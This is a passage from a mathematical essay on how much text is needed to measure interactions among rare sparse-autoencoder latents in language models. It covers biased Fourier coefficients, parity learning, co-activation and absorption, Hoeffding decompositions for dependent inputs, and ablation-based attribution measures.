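To measure an interaction among k latents that each fire independently with probability p, an observer needs on the order of 1/p^k tokens. In the illustrative dictionary, this is 10,000 tokens for a single latent, 100 million for a pair and a trillion for a triple. The observer can record which latents fire on each token and what score the model gives, but can't choose the inputs or switch latents off.

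### Two ways to count the tokens

One way to see an interaction is to estimate its biased Fourier coefficient, f̂(S). This coefficient is the average of f(x)φ_S(x), so the observer can multiply the score on each token by φ_S(x) and average the results. O'Donnell analyses this estimate for functions with values −1 and 1 under the uniform distribution. Every product is then −1 or 1, so O(log(1/δ)/ε²) random examples are enough to estimate the coefficient to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

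For rare latents, let τ be the standard deviation of the score due to everything except the interaction in question. The average of φ_S² is 1, so the estimate from n tokens has a standard error of about τ/√n. If the interaction has an index of 1, its coefficient is s^k, or about p^(k/2). This is larger than the standard error when

n > τ²/p^k.

For a pair at p = 0.0001, the right-hand side is 100 million times τ². In the uniform case, s is 1/2 and the right-hand side is 16 times τ² (own calculation).

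The other way is to count co-activations. All k latents fire together with probability p^k, so n tokens contain about np^k co-activations. Each measures the joint effect with an error of about τ, and averaging them reduces the error to τ/√(np^k). The calculation also requires the score when only some of the latents fire, but estimating it adds almost nothing to the error because those tokens are much more common. An effect of 1 is larger than the error when np^k > τ², which is the same condition.

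The two calculations agree because the estimated coefficient depends almost entirely on co-activations. For a pair, φ_S is 9,999 when both latents fire and at most 1 in absolute value otherwise. The one token in 100 million where both fire therefore accounts for 99.98% of the average of φ_S².

If the latents have different firing rates, the product of their rates replaces p^k. A dense latent that fires on 15% of tokens and a rare one that fires on 0.01% fire together 15,000 times in a billion tokens, compared with 10 times for two rare latents.

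### What a billion tokens contain

| Latents in the set | Possible sets | Co-activations of one set in a billion tokens | Tokens for 10 co-activations | Sets active on one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 × 10^11 | 10 | 1 billion | 4,950 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^17 | 0.001 | 10 trillion | 161,700 |
| 4 | 4.2 × 10^22 | 0.0000001 | 10^17 | 3.9 million |

A given set of k latents appears at least once on average if np^k is at least 1. Solving for k gives the highest observable order:

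k = log n / log(1/p).

For a billion tokens and p = 0.0001, this is 9/4 = 2.25, so the observer sees a typical pair but not a typical triple. Each further order takes 10,000 times as much text. The same billion tokens would be enough for order 3 at p = 0.001, and for order 10 if the latents all fired on 15% of tokens (own calculation).

Appearing once is a low bar. If we require ten co-activations, the highest order for a billion tokens falls to exactly 2.

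The number of co-activations also varies by chance, even though every pair is equally likely to fire together. In a billion tokens, about 23 million pairs never fire together, while the most frequent pair does so about 40 times. About 99.9% of triples never appear, and nearly all of the others appear once. A triple that appears once gives only one score, which isn't enough to separate a three-way effect from everything else that affected that token.

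### Testing every pair at once

The observer can use the same text to test every pair, because one batch of examples is enough to estimate all the low-degree coefficients (O'Donnell leaves the proof as an exercise). But if the observer tests 500 billion pairs at the usual 5% significance level, about 25 billion will appear to interact even if none do.

To keep the chance of even one false result across all pairs at 5%, the observer has to raise the threshold from about 2 standard errors to 7.4. For one pair chosen in advance, a 90% chance of detecting an interaction with an effect equal to τ requires about 10.5 co-activations, or a billion tokens. If the observer tests all pairs, it requires about 76 co-activations, or 7.6 billion tokens. The required sample size rises by a factor of only 7 because it depends on the logarithm of the number of tests. These figures assume normally distributed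 errors, which is optimistic when a few extreme scores can dominate an average of ten.

Noise from other interactions is likely to be a bigger problem. In the earlier example where 2% of pairs interact, all with indexes of the same size, about 100 interacting pairs are active on an average token. If their effects are the only noise, τ is ten times the effect of one pair. Finding a particular interaction among all pairs then takes about 7,600 co-activations, or 760 billion tokens, even after the observer has subtracted the effects of single latents.

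Learning all the pair effects well enough to predict the score is harder still. Each estimated coefficient has a squared error of about τ²/n. With 500 billion pairs and a billion tokens, these errors add up to 500τ², so a prediction that used every estimated pair would be far worse than one that used none. Reducing the total to a tenth of τ² would take five trillion tokens. An observer with less text has to keep only the largest estimates and will miss many weaker interactions.

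Showing that pair interactions matter in total takes much less text than identifying any one of them. Two random tokens share two or more active latents about once in 20,000 comparisons. If pairs interact, the scores of such tokens should be slightly more similar than the separate effects of the shared latents would explain. Suppose every pair has an index of the same size and pair interactions cause nearly all the variation in the score. The extra correlation is then only about 1/5,000, but three million tokens provide about 225 million comparisons between tokens that share at least two active latents, enough to make it three times its standard error. In the same text, 97% of pairs of latents never fire together, so the observer could not yet identify their individual interactions.

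### Listing what occurred

To explain only one token, we can list just the pairs and triples of features that are active on it. This takes far less computation than testing all possible pairs and triples.

The advantage of listing only the combinations that occurred shrinks as the text gets longer. A million tokens contain about five billion pair occurrences, which cover 1% of all possible pairs. A billion tokens contain nearly every pair, so a list of the pairs that occurred is almost as long as a list of all pairs. For triples, the saving is still large at a billion tokens, because only about one in a thousand possible triples has occurred.

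Considering only the sets that have occurred stops saving much work at around 1/p^k tokens, which is also where the observer begins to have enough co-activations to measure a typical set. With much less text, the list of sets is comparatively short, but most of them have occurred only once. The observer can measure the sets if there is much more text, but by then nearly all of them have occurred and have to be considered.

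A pair can also occur without having an effect. Each token provides one score, but its active latents and pairs have 5,050 possible effects. If the function is one of the sparse juntas that Dinur and colleagues describe, the explanation of a token is short, but the token and its score aren't enough to tell which active pairs belong in it. Identifying them requires learning the coefficients from other tokens or intervening in the model.

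### How bias helps in finding the relevant variables

So far, rarity has only made the observer's task harder, but biased inputs make some problems easier, and parity is the standard example.

Under the uniform distribution, a parity of k variables is uncorrelated with every function of fewer than k variables. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* explains why this makes parities hard to learn by improving a guess step by step, as gradient descent does. A guess with most of the right variables looks no better than one with none, so the learner may have to try every set of k variables. With d variables in total, gradient-based methods with limited precision need d^Ω(k) computations, where Ω(k) means at least a constant times k.

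The obstacle is computation, since the number of examples needed to find an interaction among k of d variables grows only with k log d. If the output is exactly the XOR of two out of a million uniform variables, 44 examples leave less than a 5% chance that any wrong pair also fits (own calculation). Gaussian elimination, a standard way of solving linear equations, can find the right variables quickly when there is no noise, but researchers conjecture that finding them from noisy data is computationally hard for every algorithm.

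Bias removes this obstacle by making the parity correlate with each of its variables. Switching on one latent in a parity of k latents changes the output by an average of (1 − 2p)^(k−1). This is zero at p = 1/2 when k ≥ 2, and close to 1 when p is much smaller than 1/k. The learner can therefore test the variables one at a time. According to *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, the computation required is linear in d. It is exponential in k if p stays a fixed distance from 1/2, but polynomial in k if each variable takes its rarer value with probability 1/k.

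The same paper tests the idea on a parity of 20 variables out of 100, using a small two-layer network. At first the inputs are biased, so that each variable takes its rarer value one time in 40. Later they are uniform. The network learns the parity in 16,000 epochs, whereas a network trained only on uniform inputs has made no measurable progress after 25,000. During the biased phase, the error on uniform inputs stays at 1/2, no better than guessing, and drops to zero soon after the switch. The network seems to find the relevant variables in the first phase and learn how they combine in the second.

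Too much bias slows training. For a parity of 10 variables out of 100, training was generally fastest when p was close to 0 or 1, but at 0.001 and 0.999, the most extreme values tested, it took more than 100,000 iterations. This is probably because all ten relevant variables then take their more common value on 99% of inputs (own calculation), so most examples contain no information about the parity.

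*Decision trees are PAC-learnable from most product distributions* (Kalai and Teng, 2008) proves a similar result for a more general class of functions, decision trees, which check one variable at a time and use the result to determine which variable to check next. The paper gives each variable its own firing probability and perturbs these probabilities at random. It proves that, with high probability, if a set of variables has a large coefficient, all its subsets have fairly large ones too. An algorithm can therefore learn a decision tree in polynomial time by starting with single variables and extending only the sets whose coefficients are large. Nobody knew how to learn decision trees in polynomial time from uniform inputs.

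The perturbation matters for the selection function, in which latent 1 selects between latents 2 and 3. Latent 1 has an index of p₂ − p₃ (own calculation), which is zero when the two rates are equal. A random perturbation almost always makes the rates different, so the index is no longer zero.

Kalai and Teng assume that every probability is at least a constant distance from 0 and 1, and their guarantee weakens rapidly as that distance shrinks. One of their bounds contains the factor (2/c)^(2d) for sets of up to d variables, where c is that distance measured on a scale from −1 to 1. At p = 0.0001, c is at most 0.0002, so the factor for pairs is at least 10^16 (own calculation). In the selection function, p₂ − p₃ could hardly exceed 0.0001 if both latents are that rare.

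A newer theorem has a similar limitation. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, also shift the input distribution at random. They prove that this keeps the single-variable coefficients of all relevant variables above a constant size, and that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent can learn any function of a few variables from about d² examples. But at p = 0.0001, a single latent's coefficient is a hundredth of its average effect, so it can't stay at a constant size as p falls. And with a million latents, d² is a trillion examples.

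### Knowing which latents matter is not knowing which interact

Even when single effects are easy to measure, they may provide little information about interactions. Detecting a coefficient f̂(S) takes roughly 1/f̂(S)² tokens if the noise τ is 1.

| Tokens needed (own calculation) | Single latent, p = 0.5 | Pair, p = 0.5 | Single latent, p = 0.0001 | Pair, p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 4 | no interaction | 10,000 | no interaction |
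| OR of two | 16 | 16 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| XOR of two | no single effect | 4 | 10,000 | 25 million |
| AND of two | 16 | 16 | 1 trillion | 100 million |

At p = 0.0001, the single-latent coefficients of XOR, s(1 − 2p), are only 0.02% smaller than those of the plain sum. Measuring a difference this small would take 250 billion tokens, 10,000 times as many as measuring the pair directly. Even then, the result would be ambiguous, because a sum whose two effects were each 0.02% weaker would have the same single-latent coefficients.

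The opposite problem occurs with AND, whose latents have almost no effect alone. A search that starts with single latents would need 10,000 times as much text to detect either one as it would take to measure the pair directly.

If single effects are visible, as they are for OR and XOR, the observer can first screen all million latents for effects of size τ, which takes about 450,000 tokens. If 1,000 latents pass, the observer has about 500,000 pairs left to test instead of 500 billion. The text required to detect an interaction of size τ falls only from 7.6 billion tokens to 4.4 billion, because testing fewer pairs lowers the threshold for significance but each pair still fires together only once in 100 million tokens.

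Bias therefore reduces the computation needed to find an interaction, but not the amount of text. A few dozen examples with uniform inputs can contain enough information to identify an XOR, and the hard part is searching through the pairs. When latents are rare, the relevant variables are easy to find, but there may be too few co-activations to determine how they combine. Kalai and Teng point out that screening is also limited because a decision tree of moderate size can involve every variable, in which case finding the relevant ones doesn't rule any out.

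Text also cannot show how a function behaves on patterns that never occur. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* describes a function that equals one parity when at most 3/8 of the variables are on and a different parity when more are on. If each variable is on a quarter of the time, a learner with a reasonable number of examples will never see one where the second parity applies. Similarly, text in which about 100 latents fire per token gives no direct evidence about patterns with only ten active latents.

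Co-activations are not scarce when the relevant variables often fire together. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that gradient descent on a two-layer network can learn parities from such inputs. Half of their examples are uniformly random. In the other half, the relevant variables are all on or all off, with equal probability, and the irrelevant ones are still uniformly random. The number of relevant variables, k, is odd, so when they all agree, the parity depends only on whether they are on or off. Each relevant variable is therefore correlated with the parity, which lets the first step of training pick these variables out. Later steps use both kinds of examples to learn how the variables combine.

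The theorem requires k to be at most about the tenth root of the number of variables, which is 4 for a million variables if we ignore the constant. Daniely and Malach also prove that a linear classifier built on a fixed set of features can't learn these parities unless the number of features or the size of the weights is exponential in k. But the relevant variables in their inputs are correlated, so the inputs are not p-biased. All k variables fire together on more than a quarter of the examples, however large k is, whereas k independent latents with p = 0.0001 would all fire together with probability 10^(−4k).

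## What changes when features do not fire independently?

Some pairs of latents fire together far more often than they would if they were independent, and other pairs never fire together. The on/off polynomial of a function stays the same, because it doesn't involve probabilities. But the amount of text needed to measure an interaction can be many times larger or smaller, and the squared biased coefficients no longer add up to the variance. If two latents never fire together, their interaction can't be determined from any amount of text.

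### Measurements of joint firing

In a project from summer 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often pairs of latents fire on the same token and compared the results with pᵢpⱼ, the frequency expected if the latents fired independently. They used SAEs with 768 to 49,152 latents for GPT-2 Small, as well as Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The observed frequencies were more spread out than independence predicts. Many pairs fired together much less often than expected, and some fired together more often. The group that fired together more often than expected shrank as the SAEs grew.

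The shortfalls are hard to interpret in wide dictionaries. About 30 latents fire per token in the widest GPT-2 dictionary. At that rate, an average pair of independent latents would fire together less than once in two million tokens (own calculation), the size of one of the project's samples. A count of zero is therefore weak evidence that two latents fire together less often than independent ones would.

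Clarke and colleagues grouped latents by how often they fire together. For each pair, they divided the number of tokens on which both latents fire by the number on which at least one does. They then dropped the weakest links until no group had more than 200 latents. Many groups consist of a hub and several spokes. One group in Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "of" in phrases such as "one of" and "all of". The hub fires on all of these phrases, while the spokes for "some of" and "all of" fire together on phrases whose meaning falls between the two. The relative strength of these two spokes distinguishes "many of" from "almost all of", which on/off variables cannot do.

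A group of eight latents in GPT-2 has one latent for each day of the week and a hub latent. On its own, the hub looks like a second Tuesday latent. When it fires with any of the day latents, it indicates that the token has no space before it, so its role is clear only from the combination.

This way of measuring overlap favours latents with similar firing rates. If one latent fires on 1% of tokens and a second fires on 0.01%, always together with the first, their overlap is only 0.01 (own calculation). The search for groups can therefore miss a very strong form of dependence, in which one latent firing implies that another fires.

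### Parents, children and absorption

Such implications are common in language. For example, every token that is the word "short" also has the feature "starts with S". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls the general feature the parent and the specific one the child. If an SAE had a latent for each feature, both would fire on "short". Training rewards the SAE for using fewer latents, so it can instead add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leave the parent latent off for that word, which is called absorption.

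They first produced it in an artificial setting with four features, whose directions were orthogonal in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 fired on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features fired independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. The researchers then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, still on 5% of inputs overall. In the new SAE, latent 0 fired only when feature 0 was on and feature 1 was off, and the direction of latent 1 became the sum of the two features' directions.

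These two features fire together on 5% of inputs, four times the 1.25% expected under independence. The two latents never fire together because of absorption, although their rates of 20% and 5% would predict 1% under independence (own calculation). How often latents fire together can therefore be misleading about how often the underlying features do.

The same thing happens in real SAEs. At layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, a latent that seems to detect an initial S stays off for "short", and a latent for the word "short" fires instead. The "short" latent's direction is only about a fifth as close to the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's is, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of the parent feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size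 or sparsity of the SAE did not solve the problem. Some of the apparent independence in wide dictionaries may therefore come from absorption.

Absorption also lengthens the list of interactions (own calculation). Suppose 100 child latents have absorbed a parent feature, and no two of the children fire together. The parent feature is then the sum of 101 latents. An interaction between the parent and one other feature becomes 101 pairs of latents instead of one, and an interaction between two such parents becomes 10,201. Additive effects remain additive, because each child's effect includes the parent's.

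### Opposite pairs

The opposite pairs of dense latents mentioned earlier are another case in which two latents rarely or never fire together. Sun and colleagues compared each latent with every other one, multiplying the cosine similarity of their encoder weights by that of their decoder weights. The product is close to 1 when the two latents' encoder weights point in opposite directions and their decoder weights do too. Identical latents would also score close to 1, but they found none. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner with a score above 0.9. The pattern appears in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and in GPT-2 and Gemma.

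These measurements cover weights, not joint firing. But an activation that gives one latent a large positive input gives its opposite a large negative one, so the two can fire together only if their biases are large compared with their thresholds. In some middle-layer pairs, the active latent often switches when the topic of the text changes. It is more natural to treat such a pair as one variable that can be positive, negative or zero.

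### How dependence alters the counts

Let R be the ratio of a pair's actual co-activation frequency to pᵢpⱼ. The expected number of co-activations is then R times the number under independence. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses a related measure, the share of one latent's firings on which the other latent also fires. Dividing this share by the other latent's firing rate gives R.

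Two latents with p = 0.0001 would fire together 10 times in a billion tokens if they were independent. If they stand for related legal terms and R is 50, they fire together 500 times, so collecting ten co-activations takes 20 million tokens. If they belong to unrelated topics and R is 0.1, they fire together once, and collecting ten takes 10 billion tokens. Both values of R are only illustrations.

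The observer also needs tokens on which only one of the latents fires. The estimated interaction combines four average scores, one for each on/off pattern of the pair. If the rest of the score has standard deviation τ and is unrelated to the pair, the squared standard error is τ² times the sum of 1/count over the four patterns, so the rarest pattern contributes the most error.

| Ratio R (own calculation) | Both fire, per billion tokens | Only latent 1 fires, per billion tokens | Tokens until the standard error falls to τ |
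|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100,000 | no amount is enough |
| 0.1 | 1 | 99,999 | 1 billion |
| 1 | 10 | 99,990 | 100 million |
| 50 | 500 | 99,500 | 2 million |
| 9,999 | 99,990 | 10 | 200 million |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0 | no amount is enough |

An interaction becomes easier to measure as the latents fire together more often, until they almost never fire apart. At R = 9,999, the observer has plenty of co-activations but hardly any tokens for measuring what each latent does alone.

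Most pairs can't have a high R. If exactly 100 latents fire on every token, each token has 4,950 active pairs, whichever latents they are. Suppose all latents have the same firing rate and 1% of pairs have R = 50. Those pairs account for about half of all co-activations, so the other 99% have an average R of about 0.5, and a typical one needs twice as much text as before. The average R can rise if the number of active latents varies a lot. With a mean of 100 active latents and a standard deviation of 50 instead of 10, the average R is 1.24.

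The gain can be much larger for triples. Three latents with p = 0.0001 would fire together only 0.001 times in a billion tokens if they were independent. If all three fire on 1% of the tokens where any given one fires, they fire together 1,000 times. Interactions within a group such as the "of" latents may therefore be measurable at higher orders than interactions within a random set.

### What text cannot determine

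If latents 1 and 2 never fire together, these two functions agree on every token:

5x₁ + 5x₂ and 5x₁ + 5x₂ − 5x₁x₂.

If the effects add, both latents together would give 10. If either latent is enough, both together would still give 5. Both cases fit the text equally well, as does any other coefficient for x₁x₂. The coefficient is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine it.

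Without absorption, a parent and child latent pose a slightly different problem because the child never fires alone. In the text, we observe scores when neither latent fires, when only the parent fires, and when both fire. From these scores we can calculate how much the child adds when the parent is on, but we can't separate the child's own effect from its interaction with the parent.

A combination of latents that never appears in a dataset may be rare rather than impossible. Even if all the latents in the illustrative dictionary are independent, about 23 million pairs never fire together in a billion tokens. But if two dense latents each fire on 30% of tokens, 200 tokens without a co-activation are already overwhelming evidence against independence.

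The missing coefficient makes no difference when we predict the model's scores on the same kind of text, so we can set it to zero. It matters if unusual text or an edit to the activation turns both latents on.

### Which parts of the mathematics survive

If f is defined on every pattern, its Möbius coefficients and exact degree do not depend on the distribution of the patterns. But a biased coefficient is an average over that distribution, and its formulas rely on independence at several points.

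The first change is that the basis functions are no longer orthogonal. For two latents that each fire with probability p, the average of φ₁φ₂ is their correlation, p(R − 1)/(1 − p), where R is the rate at which they fire together divided by the rate expected under independence. At p = 0.0001 and R = 50, the correlation is only 0.005, so the functions for single rare latents remain nearly orthogonal. For two dense latents that each fire on 30% of tokens and never together, the correlation is −0.43.

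The pair function φ₁φ₂ changes much more. Its average square is 1 under independence and about R for rare latents. A pair interaction with R = 50 therefore contributes roughly 50 times as much variance as it would under independence, and one with R = 0 contributes almost none.

Many tiny correlations can together break Parseval's identity. Suppose exactly 100 of a dictionary's million latents fire on every token. The number of active latents, x₁ + … + x_m, is then constant, so its variance is zero. Under independence, the variance would be about 100, the sum of the squared coefficients of the single latents. If the latents are interchangeable, the correlation between any two is only about −0.000001, but there are enough pairs to reduce the variance from about 100 to zero.

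Dependence can also make a regression show an interaction that doesn't exist. Under independence, a regression on a constant, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ gives the right interaction even though it omits every other latent. Suppose instead that latent 3 fires on 60% of the tokens where latents 1 and 2 fire together, and almost nowhere else. If latent 3 adds 1 to the score and latents 1 and 2 have no effect, the regression gives an interaction of about 0.6 between latents 1 and 2 (own calculation).

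The average interaction also becomes ambiguous, because it depends on which tokens are included. In the majority of three latents, the difference for the pair {1,2} is 1 when latent 3 is off and −1 when it is on. With the same firing pattern for latent 3, the average is close to 1 over all tokens but −0.2 over tokens where latents 1 and 2 both fire. Under independence, the two averages would be equal. The average over tokens where both fire better describes what the pair does when it occurs.

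### Separate rates

The simplest change is to give each latent its own firing rate pᵢ. This requires only a million numbers for the illustrative dictionary, and all the formulas still hold. But it still assumes that latents fire independently, so on its own it does not address R.

When the dependence comes from mixing different kinds of text, it helps to analyse each kind separately, with its own firing rates. Suppose two latents fire only in legal documents, independently and on 1% of the tokens there, and legal documents make up 1% of the text. Each latent has an overall rate of 0.0001, and R is 100. If we analyse legal documents separately, R is 1. However, each analysis then has less text, and someone has to choose the categories. Separate rates can't remove the dependence between a parent and its child, or between two opposite latents, because those dependences hold within every kind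 of text.

### Dictionaries with exactly k active latents

TopK SAEs need a different correction. The TopK SAE in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), for example, has 82,944 latents and allows 64 to be active on a token. A slice of the cube is the set of patterns in which exactly k variables are on. Mathematicians usually treat all patterns in a slice as equally likely.

Because the number of active latents has zero variance, the m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of the latents must sum to zero, so the correlation between any two latents is −1/(m − 1). The ratio R is close to (k − 1)/k, or 0.984 for k = 64, so the co-activation counts hardly change.

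The polynomial, however, is no longer unique. Whenever latent 1 fires on a slice, exactly k − 1 others do too, so

x₁ = (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + … + x₁x_m)/(k − 1).

With a million latents and k = 100, an effect of 1 from latent 1 alone gives exactly the same scores as 999,999 interactions of about 0.01 each, one between latent 1 and every other latent. We can't say whether latent 1 acts alone or through pairs until we choose a convention.

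*Orthogonal basis for functions over a slice of the Boolean hypercube* (Filmus, 2014) uses harmonic polynomials, whose partial derivatives add up to zero. The coefficients of single latents therefore add up to zero, and so do the coefficients of all the pairs that contain a given latent. Similar rules apply to larger sets. For k up to m/2, exactly one harmonic polynomial of degree at most k represents each function on the slice. The polynomial for the number of active latents is the constant k.

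The orthogonal basis consists of products of differences such as x₁ − x₂, added together in a particular way. For one latent b, the basis function is

x₁ + … + x_{b−1} − (b − 1)x_b,

which compares latent b with all the latents before it. The basis has its own version of Parseval's identity, in which each squared coefficient is multiplied by the average square of its basis function. It is orthogonal under any distribution that treats all latents alike.

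The disadvantage is that the basis depends on the order in which we number the latents. Renumbering them changes the individual coefficients but not the share of variance at each level, because the levels are orthogonal to one another in any order. The basis is therefore better for measuring how much variance comes from pairs than for identifying which pairs it comes from.

Influence also has to be defined differently, because flipping one latent would move the input off the slice. Filmus instead swaps the states of two latents and measures how much the function changes. For a function of degree d, the total influence, suitably scaled, still lies between the variance and d times the variance.

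The basis is useful for problems in which the items are interchangeable. *Statistical and Computational Phase Transitions in Group Testing* (2022) applies it to finding a few infected people by testing pooled samples. In a real TopK dictionary, latents fire at unequal rates and form groups. The slice accounts for the fixed number of active latents, but not for their unequal rates or grouping.

### Decompositions for dependent inputs

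The most general remedy extends a 1948 decomposition by Wassily Hoeffding, which splits a function of independent inputs into one component for each set of inputs. The p-biased Fourier expansion is the special case for on/off inputs. Later versions allow dependent inputs by requiring a weaker condition called hierarchical orthogonality. For example, the component for {1,2} must be orthogonal to every function of latent 1 alone or latent 2 alone, but the components for {1} and {2} may be correlated. Part of the function's variance then comes from covariances between components, which cannot be assigned to any single set.

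These versions need some limit on the dependence. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) requires that, however the inputs are split into two groups, the joint probability is at least a fixed positive multiple of what it would be if the groups were independent. That rules out pairs that never fire together. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, replace this requirement with two milder assumptions. Roughly, no group of inputs may completely determine another, and correlations between groups may not be too strong. A TopK dictionary violates the first assumption, because the states of all latents but one determine the state of the last. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues also show that, given the first assumption, all the components are orthogonal only when the inputs are independent.

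For on/off inputs there is an explicit basis. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, define

ψ_S(x) = ± 1/(2^|S| · p_S(x)),

where p_S(x) is the probability that the latents in S have the states they have in x. The sign is plus if an even number of them are on and minus otherwise. To see why this works, fix all but one latent in S and average over the last. Its two states have opposite signs, and multiplying by their probabilities cancels the denominators, so the average is zero.

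For a function of two latents, the variance of the pair's component is (Δ₁₂f)² divided by the sum of 1/probability over the four on/off patterns (own calculation). The same sum determines how much text an observer needs. At p = 0.0001, a pair with R = 50 has about 50 times the variance of an independent pair with the same interaction.

The decomposition's coefficients are unique exactly when every pattern has positive probability. The 2025 paper acknowledges that there is no standard way to choose them when some patterns never occur, and suggests a regression that penalizes large coefficients and favours having few nonzero ones. For two latents that never fire together, ψ₁₂ averages −1/4 instead of 0 (own calculation), so hierarchical orthogonality requires leaving it out. The constant and the two single-latent functions can already describe every score in the text.

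The basis functions aren't orthogonal, so we have to find all 2^m coefficients together by solving a system of linear equations, which takes an enormous amount of computation for a large dictionary. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, put the practical limit for a complete solution at around 10,000 patterns, or 13 on/off latents. With sparse data, they need only as many basis functions as there are distinct patterns, but more than one choice of functions works. For many inputs, their method guarantees only the single-input effects and one remainder that contains all the interactions.

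There is a formula for the basis but not for its coefficients, which may explain why *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still calls the computation a difficult and open problem for dependent inputs. It appeared three months after the paper on categorical inputs announced an exact solution. *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, by Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), gives a related result for continuous inputs. That result can't be used to restore the firing strengths that on/off variables discard, because it requires a joint density that stays above zero throughout the range, and a latent's strength is exactly zero on nearly every token.

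These methods are more realistic for small groups of latents, especially if we first merge those that exclude each other. The categorical paper warns that splitting one variable with several values into separate on/off variables creates fictitious interactions between them. The seven weekday latents in GPT-2 are close to being such a variable. Treated separately, they form 21 pairs whose interactions we can't determine from text. We could replace them with one variable that has eight values, one for each day and one for no day. With the hub, this gives 16 patterns instead of 256, which is few enough to solve exactly. The solution is unique if all 16 patterns occur.

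## What do ablations of the active features measure?

An ablation experiment measures how the latents active on one token combine to produce the model's output there. The experimenter removes some of them from the activation, runs the rest of the model and records the change in the score. The result depends on the token, on which latents the experimenter selects and on how often each one stays in. The biased Fourier coefficients of the full dictionary describe shares of the variation across all text, which an ablation on one token does not measure.

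### Two cubes

The full cube contains the on/off patterns of all million latents. The text determines how likely each pattern is, and a latent is on with probability p = 0.0001. The much smaller mask cube contains the masks for K latents that are all active on one token. The experimenter chooses the probability q, from 0 to 1, that a mask keeps a given latent.

Two given latents fire together on only one token in 100 million, but with masks, that one token is enough to measure their interaction. The model runs on it four times: with both latents, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither. All four runs use the same text, so differences between texts add no noise. A latent that is "on" in these runs keeps the strength it has on that token.

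However, the result holds for only one background. Suppose 100 latents are active and the experimenter masks different subsets of 16 of them, so that the other 84 stay on in every run. If the score is a function of the full on/off pattern with Möbius coefficients a(S), the measured coefficient for a pair {i,j} of the 16 is the sum of a({i,j} ∪ C) over all subsets C of the 84 (own calculation). This sum combines the pair's own coefficient with those of all larger sets whose other members are among the 84. The same pair can therefore have a different measured coefficient on another token, where different latents are active.

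### Common ablations are choices of q

Let g(M) be the score when the mask keeps the latents in M. The formulas for the p-biased cube apply to g, with q in place of p and K in place of m. The effect of latent i is again a difference averaged over random masks of the other selected latents.

When q is near 0, the masks remove nearly all the other latents, so the experiment adds one latent to an almost empty background. When q is near 1, it removes one latent from an almost full set, an approach known as leave-one-out. Setting q = 1/2 weights all masks equally and gives the Banzhaf index. The Shapley value averages the effect over all q from 0 to 1.

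Researchers use the same schemes to estimate how much each training example contributes to a model. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) describes each scheme by how many other examples are present when one is added. Leave-one-out always includes all the others, the Banzhaf version draws the number from a binomial distribution, and the Shapley version makes every number equally likely. For 16 latents, averaging the binomial distribution over q also makes every number equally likely, with a probability of 1/16 for each number of other latents from 0 to 15 (own calculation). *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) applies the p-biased Fourier basis to random subsets of a training set, where the researcher also chooses p.

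| Ablation | q | Other latents kept, out of 15 | Effect of latent 1 in an AND of two | Effect of latent 1 in an OR of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add to an empty background | near 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | 7.5 on average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley | averaged from 0 to 1 | 0 to 15, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out | near 1 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

If either of two latents is enough to produce the output (an OR), removing one changes nothing, so a leave-one-out experiment shows no effect for either. Adding latents one at a time to an empty background shows no effect for either latent in an AND, where the output requires both. The Banzhaf and Shapley values are nonzero for both latents in both functions, but they are the same for AND as for OR. The pair's interaction distinguishes the two functions, since it is 1 for AND and −1 for OR at every q (own calculation).

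Marichal and Mathonet show that the Banzhaf index is also an average over q, but with a separate unknown probability for each player instead of one that all players share.

### The additivity residual

Ma and colleagues use masks with q = 1/2 to test how well a sum of single effects predicts the score. For each prompt, they take the activation h at one layer and token and select the 16 latents with the largest values. If latent i has strength zᵢ and direction dᵢ, the activation under mask M is

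h(M) = h − Σ_{i∉M} zᵢdᵢ.

The unselected latents and the SAE's reconstruction error stay in h, so a mask that keeps all 16 latents leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Rebuilding the activation from the kept latents alone would change the behaviour even with all 16 kept, and the experiment would measure the SAE's reconstruction more than the original model.

The SAE Additivity Residual of order r, or SAR_r, is the fraction of the variance across masks that remains after the best approximation with terms of at most r latents. In Fourier terms, it is

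SAR_r = Σ_{|S|>r} ĝ(S)² / Σ_{|S|≥1} ĝ(S)²,

where ĝ(S) is the biased Fourier coefficient of S, with q in place of p. A first-order residual of 0.05 therefore means that the best sum of single effects explains 95% of the variance. At q = 1/2, each pair adds (E[Δᵢⱼg])²/16 to the numerator. If the rest of the model computed a linear function of the activation plus a constant, the first-order residual would be zero, so a positive value is due to non-linear computation in later layers.

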